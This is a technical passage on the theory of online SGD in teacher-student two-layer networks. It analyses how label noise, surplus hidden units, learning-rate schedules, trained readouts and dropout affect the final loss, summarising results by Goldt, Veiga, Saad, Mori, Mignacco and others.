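The first term comes from the loss and shrinks the unit's weight vector towards zero. The second term comes from the noise. Each noisy label moves the weight vector slightly along the current input $x$, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of the noise. When $x$ has many components, it is almost perpendicular to the weight vector, so a step in either direction makes the vector longer. The vector follows a random walk, so its average position stays at zero while its average squared distance from zero grows.

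At $q=0$ the pull vanishes but the noise term does not, so a student placed at zero loss moves away from it. The noiseless fixed point is therefore no longer a fixed point, though Goldt and colleagues describe it as becoming unstable. The surplus unit settles where the two terms balance, at $q=\eta\sigma^2/2$. A small surplus unit adds $q/\pi$ to the loss, so the resulting error is $\eta\sigma^2/(2\pi)$.

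The noise term is proportional to $\eta^2$ and the pull to $\eta$, so a smaller learning rate leaves a smaller error. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that learning curves for different noise levels look the same until the student leaves its first plateau. The difference in scaling also explains this observation, because the noise takes a long time to build up.

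### The formula for erf units

The full calculation has to let all the units change at once. For a student with five units and a teacher with two, this takes 35 overlap equations. Goldt and colleagues reduce them to eight for any $K$ and $M$ by assuming that units in the same role have the same overlaps. For example, all specialised units share one length, and all surplus units share another.

They then write each of the eight numbers as its value at zero loss plus $\sigma^2$ times an unknown correction. Keeping only terms proportional to $\sigma^2$ and setting the rates of change to zero leaves equations that they can solve for the corrections. The general answer fills more than two pages, but for small learning rates it reduces to

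$$\epsilon=\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(L+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

With $M=2$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.01$, a student without surplus units ends at a loss of about $9.2\times10^{-7}$. Adding three surplus units raises the loss to about $3.3\times10^{-6}$, 3.6 times as much. When Goldt and colleagues ran SGD at these settings with 784 inputs and random starting weights, the final losses closely matched their full formula.

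The noise is so weak that these errors are tiny compared with the losses in the ReLU traps, which are a few thousandths or more. With $\sigma=0.3$ and $\eta=0.2$, each surplus unit would add about 0.003, comparable to the loss in the three-unit trap.

The small-$\eta$ formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of $L$, so it underestimates the error for a wide student with a large learning rate. When $K=M=2$, the full result diverges at $\eta\approx2.3$, where even a student trained on clean labels stops converging reliably.

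### Why a surplus unit costs more than a useful one

Goldt and colleagues explain the two terms by considering a student with a single unit. If its teacher also has one unit, with squared scaled length $T$, the final loss is

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\pi\sqrt{2T+1}} .$$

Setting $T=1$ gives the contribution of one specialised unit, and $T=0$ gives that of one surplus unit. A surplus unit therefore behaves as if learning from a teacher unit with zero weights. Its own weights are zero on average, which is correct, but they fluctuate, and any fluctuation adds to the loss.

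Although a surplus unit has nothing to learn, it adds $\sqrt3$ times as much error as a specialised unit because of the slope of the activation function. A unit's slope $g'$ determines both how far a noisy label moves the unit and how strongly the loss pulls it back. The average squared slope scales both effects and cancels when they balance, so a specialised unit and a lone surplus unit end up at the same squared distance from their targets, $\eta\sigma^2/2$.

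The wandering affects the specialised unit's output less because its weighted sums are often large enough to put it on the flat parts of the erf curve, where a small change in the weights barely changes the output. Its average squared slope is $2/(\pi\sqrt3)$, whereas a unit with zero weights is always at the steepest point, where the squared slope is $2/\pi$.

The same reasoning gives a general rule for small learning rates and readouts of 1:

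$$\epsilon\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\langle g'(\lambda_k)^2\big\rangle .$$

The rule reproduces the erf formula of Goldt and colleagues, although they do not write their result this way. It also covers students whose surplus units end up as a cancelling pair, $u$ and $-u$, which they saw in some runs. Each unit in such a pair still responds to noise. It adds as much error as a specialised unit if both vectors are as long as a teacher vector, and more if they are shorter.

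### Linear networks rule out two other explanations

Two features of erf networks could have explained why the error grows with $L$. Their units specialise, leaving the surplus units with no teacher unit to match. A student with more units also has a wider output range, since $K$ erf units with readouts of 1 can produce any value between $-K$ and $K$.

Goldt and colleagues tested both explanations with linear units, $g(z)=z$. Linear units do not specialise, because the output depends only on the sum of their weight vectors. The output range depends on the size of the weights, whatever the number of units. The error still grows with width:

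$$\epsilon=\frac{\eta\sigma^2(L+M)}{4-2\eta(L+M)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2(L+M)}{4}\quad\text{for small }\eta .$$

So the effect requires neither specialisation nor output range. At the same settings as before, the loss is about $2.6\times10^{-6}$ with two student units and $7.1\times10^{-6}$ with five. The best linear student has one unit, regardless of how many the teacher has.

Goldt and colleagues attribute this to redundant parameters that pick up fluctuations from the noise. In the linear case, every unit has slope 1, so each example changes all $K$ weight vectors by the same amount, and their sum moves $K$ times as far as a single weight vector would. A linear student with $K$ units therefore learns exactly like a one-unit student with learning rate $K\eta$. Substituting $K\eta$ for $\eta$ in the one-unit loss, $\eta\sigma^2/(4-2\eta)$, and using $K=L+M$ gives the formula above.

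Because all the units move together, their errors add up instead of averaging out, which is a simple form of interference between units. With two units, each noisy label changes the output twice as much as with one, so the squared error from a single label is four times as large. But both units also respond to the error, so the student corrects it twice as fast and the final loss is only twice as large. Surplus erf units with very small weights behave nearly the same way, because erf is almost linear near zero.

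If extra width acts like a higher learning rate, lowering the rate in proportion should cancel the effect. With $\eta=1/K$, the linear formula gives $\sigma^2/2$ at every width. The cancellation is incomplete for erf students, where Goldt and colleagues find that the loss still rises with $L$ at first and then levels off at a value that does not depend on $M$. This happens because setting $\eta=1/K$ in the small-$\eta$ formula turns the sum over units into an average, and each added surplus unit brings that average closer to a surplus unit's larger contribution to the error.

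### ReLU students and other changes to the set-up

Goldt and colleagues could not do the full calculation for ReLU, so they relied on simulations. The final loss was proportional to the learning rate and the noise variance, and it grew linearly with the number of surplus units for teachers with 4 and 16 units. All the student's ReLU units stayed active and contributed to the output, rather than pairing off with teacher units as erf units do.

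The slope rule predicts this scaling. A ReLU unit has slope 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half, so its average squared slope is ½ whatever the direction of its weight vector. The predicted loss is $\eta\sigma^2K/8$. With five student units and the settings used above, that is $3.1\times10^{-6}$, close to the value for erf. A ReLU student cannot reduce this loss by dividing the teacher's function differently among its active units, because every active unit adds the same amount.

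In experiments by Goldt and colleagues, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, never lowered the final loss of a student with surplus units, even though those units ought to have zero weights. In an example with four teacher units, more decay led to more error. This is probably because decay also shrinks the weights of the units that match the teacher, and the resulting systematic error soon outweighs the small gain from shrinking the surplus units' weights.

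When the gradient was averaged over a mini-batch of fresh examples, in runs with $\sigma=0.1$ and batches of up to 20,000 examples, the final loss fell until the batch reached about 100 examples and then stayed roughly constant. Averaging $b$ labels divides the noise variance by $b$, so the loss should have kept falling as $1/b$, and Goldt and colleagues do not explain why it levelled off. At every batch size, surplus units remained harmful and the best student was as wide as its teacher. A mini-batch of $b$ examples also uses $b$ times as much data per step.

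The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, but real inputs have more structure. Goldt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits but still generated the labels with a random teacher. The loss depended on $L$ in the same way, within experimental error.

In practice, a student usually sees each example many times, unlike in the online theory. With 784 inputs, a four-unit teacher and 39,200 training examples, the best erf and ReLU students had four units, as that theory predicts. With 3,136 examples, the same as the number of first-layer weights in a four-unit student, the best erf and ReLU students had more than four units. Stopping each run at its lowest population loss gave the same pattern. Extra units made linear students worse with both training sets.

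The rule that each surplus unit adds error holds when examples are plentiful, but it can reverse when they are scarce. The derivation no longer holds once examples repeat, because the weights then depend on the particular noise in their labels. *Noise, Regularizers and Unrealizable Scenarios in On-line Learning From Restricted Training Sets*, by Xiong and Saad, studies noisy labels in this setting with a method from statistical physics that tracks the training error and the population loss separately. Goldt and colleagues still regard a complete theory as an open problem.

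### A floor that depends on the learning rate

At a constant learning rate $\eta$, further training can't remove the leftover error. Halving $\eta$ halves the loss at which the student settles but roughly doubles the number of examples needed to get there.

Because of this trade-off, a student with surplus units needs more data to reach the same loss. In the erf example with $M=2$, a student with three surplus units needs a learning rate 3.6 times lower to match the loss of a student with none, and therefore roughly 3.6 times as many examples. Goldt and colleagues note that this agrees with statistical learning theory, in which larger models can perform as well as smaller ones given more data.

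Veiga, Stephan and colleagues tested how the loss floor depends on the learning rate when the student has surplus units, in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022). The student had eight erf units with readouts fixed at ⅛, and the teacher had four with readouts fixed at ¼. At a constant learning rate, the loss settled at a value proportional to $\eta\sigma^2$.

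They then scaled the learning rate $\eta$ with the number of inputs $N$ as $N^{-\delta}$. If the floor is proportional to $\eta$, it should also fall as $N^{-\delta}$. For $\delta=\tfrac12$, the fitted exponents were −0.458, −0.494 and −0.497 at three noise levels. For $\delta=\tfrac14$, they were −0.201, −0.295 and −0.201, a rougher match but still consistent with the prediction.

In this regime, which Veiga and colleagues call perfect learning, the loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely many inputs. At any finite $N$ a small floor remains. The number of examples needed grows as $N^{1+\delta}$. With 1,000 inputs and $\delta=\tfrac12$, the floor falls and the amount of data rises by a factor of about 32, ignoring constants. If the learning rate instead grows with $N$, the noise dominates, and in the limit the student's overlaps with the teacher stay at their starting values.

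### Lowering the rate during training

A learning rate that falls during a run can remove the loss floor. Leen, Schottky and Saad derived this in *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing* for erf students with noisy labels and readouts of 1, but only for $K=M$. They set the rate to $\eta_0/\alpha$ and linearised the overlap equations around zero loss. If $\eta_0$ is large enough, the loss falls towards zero as $\sigma^2/\alpha$.

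For students with two or more units, the loss decays as $1/\alpha$ only if $\eta_0$ exceeds about 10. Without noise, the slowest part of the loss shrinks at a rate of about $0.1\eta$. With $\eta=\eta_0/\alpha$, this part falls as $\alpha^{-0.1\eta_0}$, which is slower than $1/\alpha$ when $\eta_0$ is below 10. The amount of noise only multiplies the final loss and does not affect this threshold.

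Other schedules are less effective in the long run. If the learning rate falls as $\alpha^{-p}$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, the loss also falls as $\alpha^{-p}$, because the remaining error is proportional to the current learning rate. If the rate falls faster than $1/\alpha$, the steps add up to a finite total, so the student may stop before it reaches the solution. *Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and Biroli, 2022) shows both effects for a one-dimensional, bowl-shaped loss with random noise.

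These results describe the end of training, when the student is already near zero loss. Before that, the student has to get through a plateau where its units have not yet specialised, and a low learning rate only slows training there. In *Globally Optimal Parameters for On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Rattray calculated the learning-rate schedule for the whole of training that gives the lowest loss at a chosen end time, for a student and teacher with two erf units each.

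With clean labels, the best learning rate is about 1.66 on the plateau and rises to about 1.88 once the units specialise. It drops only just before the end of training, which gives a last quick reduction in loss. With noisy labels, the best rate is also roughly constant on the plateau, but after specialisation it falls, gradually at first and eventually as $1/\alpha$. Saad and Rattray warn that the $1/\alpha$ stage may start too late to matter in many cases. A student that follows a $1/\alpha$ schedule from the start may need an extremely long time to make up for its slow progress on the plateau.

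Experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues support the same timing. They trained two-unit students on a two-unit teacher, one example at a time, and began lowering the learning rate at different moments. Students got stuck at a high loss when the rate began to fall too early, and reached a much lower loss when it began to fall later. The labels had no noise, so the experiments do not test the noise floor.

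None of these calculations of the best schedule includes surplus units. If the learning rate falls slowly enough for the student to stay near its balance point, the erf formula should still apply, with the current rate in place of $\eta$. A wide student's loss would then also go to zero, but at any moment it would be higher than that of a student with exactly $M$ units on the same schedule. The equations in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) could test this. Their method finds the best schedule for any fixed $K$ and $M$ with noisy labels, although the paper applies it to the order of examples, dropout and denoising networks.

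## When do surplus units average noise away?

When labels are noisy and readouts are fixed at 1, every surplus unit raises the student's final loss. But when Goldt and colleagues also trained the readouts of erf students, wider students ended with a lower loss at the same learning rate. They attribute this to the surplus units supplying extra estimates of the teacher's units, which the readouts average. Judging by the arithmetic of the noise, however, most of the gain comes from smaller training steps, which a narrow student could also take.

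### Several copies of each teacher unit

In one experiment, Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of a five-unit student on a teacher with two units and readout weights of 4, using $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.01$. Two student units specialised in the first teacher unit and the other three in the second, so no unit became inactive. Individual units matched their teacher units only loosely, and the first two had overlaps of about 0.85 with their teacher vector (a perfect copy would have 1). But the readout weights within each group added up to about 4, and each group's combined output was close to that of its teacher unit.

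Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution. Groups of copies can also form with clean labels, where they slow the student down. With noisy labels they lower the final loss. For a one-unit teacher with readout $v^*$ and a small learning rate, that loss is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\eta(\sigma v^*)^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K}.$$

With $v^*=1$, $\eta=0.05$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $K=5$, this gives a final loss of about $9.2\times10^{-8}$. The same student with all its readouts fixed at 1 ends at about $3.6\times10^{-6}$, roughly 40 times as high. A one-unit student ends at $4.6\times10^{-7}$, so adding four surplus units divides the loss by five in the first case but multiplies it by eight when the readouts are fixed at 1.

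Goldt and colleagues also solved the case where $K$ is any multiple of $M$. The formula is too long to print, but it agrees closely with the losses they got by integrating the overlap equations from random starts.

### Small readouts pass on less noise

Gabrié and colleagues describe the wide student as an ensemble and say that with fixed readouts only $M$ of its units can take part. This is true when the readouts are fixed at 1, but other fixed values allow every unit to take part, because the number that can do so depends on the size of the readouts.

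A noisy label moves unit $k$'s weight vector by an amount proportional to its readout $v_k$, and the readout then scales the effect of that movement on the output. The slope rule for readouts of 1 therefore gains a factor of $v_k^2$:

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\sum_{k=1}^K v_k^2\,\big\langle g'(\lambda_k)^2\big\rangle .$$

Training the readouts adds almost no noise of its own when the number of inputs $N$ is large, because each example changes a readout by an amount of order $1/N$.

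Copies of one teacher unit all have the same average squared slope, so only the sum of their squared readouts matters. If $K$ copies share a readout of $v^*$ equally, that sum is $v^{*2}/K$, and the rule gives the formula of Goldt and colleagues. Unequal shares give a larger sum, so less of the noise averages away. For a teacher readout of 1, the squared readouts of two copies sum to 0.5 if the readouts are ½ and ½, 0.58 if they are 0.3 and 0.7, and 5 if they are 2 and −1. With clean labels, all three pairs fit the teacher exactly.

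The rule also explains why some silent units add error and others don't. A unit with a readout of zero adds none, because noise in the labels doesn't change its weights or affect the output through it. A unit with zero weights and a readout of 1 adds more error than a useful unit does.

For the five-unit student in the experiment, the squared readouts sum to about 13.3 if the readouts are equal within each group. For a two-unit student with readouts of 4, they sum to 32, so the rule predicts that the five-unit student's loss is about 58% lower.

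Large students do not always reach the best arrangement. Goldt and colleagues saw some stall on a long plateau with their units unevenly distributed among the teacher units. For six student units and two teacher units with equal readouts, the rule gives a final loss only 12.5% higher for a split of four and two than for a split of three and three. With clean labels, both splits can have zero loss. Moving a unit from one group to the other therefore lowers the loss very little, which is also how Goldt and colleagues explain the stalling.

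### Noisy labels with fixed, rescaled readouts

Richert and colleagues also tested noisy labels, with the same rescaled readouts as in their clean-label runs ($\sqrt M/K$ in the student). The teacher had two erf units, the label noise had a variance of 0.01, and the learning rate was 1. For students with $K = 2$, 4 and 6 hidden units, the final loss was nearly proportional to $1/K$.

The rule predicts this. The squared readouts add up to $M/K$, so the final loss is $\eta\sigma^2M/(2\sqrt3\,\pi K)$, or about 0.0009, 0.0005 and 0.0003 for the three widths. The actual losses should be somewhat higher, especially for the narrowest student, because a learning rate of 1 is not very small.

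Richert and colleagues conclude that a student can benefit from extra width without training its second layer, but they compare students at the same learning rate. Raising the learning rate in proportion to $K$ would remove the wide student's longer plateau, but the rule predicts that it would also remove the student's advantage.

### Copies receive the same noise

An average is more accurate than its parts when their errors are at least partly independent. The copies in a denoising solution all train on the same examples with the same noisy labels. Close to the solution, they also have nearly the same slope for each input, so a noisy label pushes them all in the same direction by the same amount, and averaging them does not reduce the error.

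The loss falls because each update is smaller. With readouts of $1/K$, every copy moves $1/K$ times as far per update as the single unit of a student with a readout of 1. The average position of the copies therefore follows the path that single unit would take at a learning rate of $\eta/K$. The table gives the predicted final loss for a one-unit teacher with a readout of 1 and label noise of $\sigma=0.01$.

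| Student units | Each readout | Learning rate | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | $7.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| 5 | ⅕ | 0.05 | $9.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | $9.2\times10^{-8}$ |

Five copies with readouts of ⅕ end at the same loss as one unit at a fifth of the learning rate, and they correct their errors at the same speed, which is a fifth of the speed of the student in the first row. Raising their learning rate to 0.25 would restore the speed but bring the loss back up to $4.6\times10^{-7}$. For this teacher, adding units gives no better trade-off between final loss and number of examples than lowering the learning rate.

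For the five-unit student with readouts of 1, lowering the learning rate reduces the loss less than shrinking the readouts by the same factor. Dividing the rate by five divides the loss by five (third row), whereas dividing the readouts by five divides the sum of their squares by 25. The smaller readouts also turn the four surplus units into copies, which operate on flatter parts of the erf curve, and this lowers the loss by a further factor of 1.6.

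Copies start from different random weights, and averaging largely cancels their remaining differences in the output, so a group can be more accurate than any of its members. This does not give the wide student an advantage over a one-unit student, which has no such differences to cancel.

In the equations of Veiga and colleagues, doubling the width also has the same effect as halving the learning rate. With readouts of $1/K$, each example changes the overlaps through a learning term proportional to $\eta/K$ and a noise term proportional to $(\eta/K)^2$, so both terms depend only on the ratio of learning rate to width. Even at a constant learning rate, a student whose width grows as $N^\kappa$, with $\kappa>0$, approaches zero loss as the number of inputs $N$ grows. It needs on the order of $N^{1+\kappa}$ examples, as does a student of fixed width whose learning rate shrinks as $N^{-\kappa}$.

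### Why ReLU and linear students gain nothing from trained readouts

When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of ReLU and linear students, the final loss stayed constant as the width $K$ increased. This is better than the rise they saw with readouts of 1, but worse than the $1/K$ decline for erf students. They suggest that the ReLU and linear students lack the specialisation that the denoising solution requires.

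The conservation law for a unit's imbalance gives a more specific reason. It holds for both linear and ReLU units when the two layers have the same learning rate. If all the weights start small, each readout ends up about as large as its unit's weight vector. Suppose several ReLU units with positive readouts together reproduce a teacher unit with a weight vector of length 1 and a readout of $v^*$. Unit $k$ then contributes $v_k^2$, and these contributions must sum to $v^*$. The sum of the squared readouts is therefore $v^*$ for any number of units, so the loss does not depend on width.

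This restriction doesn't apply to erf units because the length of an erf unit's weight vector sets the shape of its response curve. Each copy's weight vector has to stay about as long as the teacher's, so only the copy's readout weight can shrink as the number of copies grows.

The conservation law doesn't apply when the readouts are fixed. Goldt and colleagues trained only the first layer of linear students, with student readouts fixed at $1/K$ and teacher readouts at $1/M$. The loss fell with width and was lower than when both layers were trained. With four orthogonal teacher units, the law makes the squared readouts of a fully trained linear student sum to about ½ at every width, whereas readouts fixed at $1/K$ have squares that sum to $1/K$.

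Goldt and colleagues were surprised to find that the weights of these students would also be a stopping point for training both layers. SGD never reached it from small random weights. The conservation law explains this too, because at that point the lengths of a wide student's weight vectors are much greater than the sizes of its readouts, and small starting weights do not have this imbalance.

### Structured inputs leave little to gain

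The components of real inputs, such as the pixels of an image, are far from independent. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of width using inputs with a simpler hidden structure. They drew $D$ random coordinates, mixed them into a much larger number $N$ of sums, and kept only the sign of each sum. The student received the $N$ signs, but the teacher computed the label from the $D$ coordinates. For comparison, MNIST images have 784 pixels, and estimates suggest that about 14 coordinates describe them.

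The labels in this model have no noise, but the student's loss stays positive even when it has more units than its teacher, because its inputs are a distorted version of the coordinates. The distortion affects the student's hidden units like random noise added to the inputs.

When both layers were trained, erf students again formed groups of copies, with every student unit specialising in exactly one teacher unit. But for teachers with one, two and four units, adding copies lowered the final loss only slightly, and by less than with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels.

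In students as wide as their teacher, the final loss also hardly depended on the learning rate. The two findings are consistent, because if copies help mainly by making the training steps smaller, they can't help much where step size makes little difference.

### When the noise parts of two units add up

Dropout gives a student's hidden units different training histories, so their errors can partly cancel. At each training step, every hidden unit stays active with probability $r$ and is otherwise switched off. An inactive unit neither contributes to the output nor changes its weights. After training, all units are active, and the student's output is multiplied by $r$ to compensate.

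Mori and Mignacco derived overlap equations for online SGD with dropout, for erf students and teachers with readouts fixed at 1. With one teacher unit, each student vector is a teacher part, $R_{i1}w^*_1$, plus a noise part, $\tilde w_i$, at right angles to it. They measure interference between two units by

$$\tilde\Delta=\frac{\tilde w_1\cdot\tilde w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}=\frac{Q_{12}-R_{11}R_{21}}{\sqrt{Q_{11}Q_{22}}} .$$

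The closed-form erf loss can depend strongly on the angle between two units' noise parts, even when the units' alignment with the teacher stays the same. Suppose both units have $R_{i1}=0.4$, which is close to the best value for two identical units, and each noise part has a squared scaled length of 0.1. The loss is 0.107 if the two noise parts are identical, 0.056 if they are at right angles, and 0.005 if they are exactly opposite.

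Mori and Mignacco compared training with and without dropout for $K=2$, $M=1$, $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, using 50,000 inputs and 250,000 examples. With dropout at an activation probability of 0.68, the final loss and $\tilde\Delta$ were both substantially lower than without it. Each unit was less well aligned with the teacher, but the noise parts were more independent, which more than made up for this.

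### How much dropout is best at the start

If all student weights start at zero, then early in training the squared length of each unit's noise part grows in proportion to $r$, the chance that the unit is active. The overlap between two units' noise parts grows in proportion to $r^2$, because both units have to be active at the same step. Their correlation is therefore $r$. Without dropout, the correlation is 1, so both units pick up the same noise.

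The factor $r$ in the final output multiplies the student's contribution to the loss again. To first order in the training time $\alpha$, the loss changes by

$$\frac{2K\eta\alpha}{\pi^2}\Big[\eta\Big(\frac M3+\sigma^2\Big)\big(r^3+(K-1)r^4\big)-M r^2\Big].$$

The $r^3$ term comes from each unit's own noise, the $r^4$ term from noise that pairs of units share, and the $r^2$ term from what the student learns about the teacher. $M/3$ is the teacher's average squared output, which counts as noise at this stage because the student cannot yet predict any of it.

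As the student gets wider, the shared noise soon dominates, since there are $K-1$ other units for each unit to share noise with. It also falls fastest when $r$ decreases. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best activation probability,

$$r^*=\frac{12M}{3s+\sqrt{3s\,\big[32(K-1)M+3s\big]}},\qquad s=\eta\,(M+3\sigma^2),$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The square root covers the whole product. Mori and Mignacco's summary prints it over the first factor only, which would give 0.16 for the settings of their experiment instead of the correct 0.77. (Their expression for the change in loss also swaps $r^3$ and $r^4$, but their derivation of $r^*$ uses the right powers.) The formula describes only the start of training, so it does not have to match the 0.68 they used for a much longer run.

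For two student units, one teacher unit and $\eta=1$, the best probability falls from 0.91 with clean labels to 0.34 at $\sigma=1$. Widening the student has a similarly strong effect, lowering the best probability at $\sigma=0.3$ from 0.77 with two student units to 0.32 with ten.

At a learning rate of 0.1, dropout helps a two-unit student at the start only if $\sigma$ exceeds about 1.6. For a ten-unit student, the threshold is about 0.42.

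These results assume a given learning rate. Mori and Mignacco show that if one also chooses the best learning rate for the start of training, the best activation probability is 1, which means no dropout. For their experiment, that learning rate would be about 0.59 instead of 1, and it falls as $1/K$ for wider students. At the start of training, dropout therefore only compensates for steps that are too large, as small readouts do. Mori and Mignacco do not extend this comparison to the rest of training.

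On the plateau that follows, dropout helps slightly even when the learning rate is close to zero and the units pick up no noise. For $K=2$ and $M=1$, the best activation probability is then about 0.93, which lowers the plateau from 0.0044 to 0.0042. For very wide students, the best probability is 11/12 regardless of the teacher's size. At larger learning rates, label noise lowers the best probability further, to about 0.88 for the two-unit student at $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$.

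### What dropout costs

A unit that is active less often learns the teacher's direction more slowly. At the start of training, dropout multiplies the cosine of the angle between a student vector and the teacher vector by $\sqrt r$, a reduction of about 18% for $r=0.68$.

Dropout can also prevent specialisation. For students as wide as their teacher and small learning rates, Mori and Mignacco found a critical activation probability that depends on $M$. Below it, small differences between the units shrink and the student stays on the plateau, so its loss remains positive even with clean labels for as long as the same level of dropout continues. At higher activation probabilities, the differences grow and the student leaves the plateau, as it does without dropout.

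Specialised students can also be left with some error. With one teacher unit, two student units and readouts of 1, the student's possible outputs far from the origin are $0$, $\pm r$ and $\pm2r$, while the teacher's are $\pm1$, so the student cannot match the teacher exactly for any $r$ between ½ and 1.

Whether dropout helps therefore depends on label noise and training time. Mori and Mignacco compared activation probabilities $r$ from 0.7 to 1 for $K=2$, $M=1$ and $\eta=0.1$. With label noise $\sigma=0.1$, little or no dropout was best throughout training. At $\sigma=1$, a student with $r=0.96$ specialised but ended with a higher loss than one with $r=0.7$, which never specialised.

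At $\sigma=0.7$, more dropout was better before specialisation and less was better afterwards, so no constant dropout rate was best throughout. Mignacco and Mori use their scheduling method to vary the activation probability during training.
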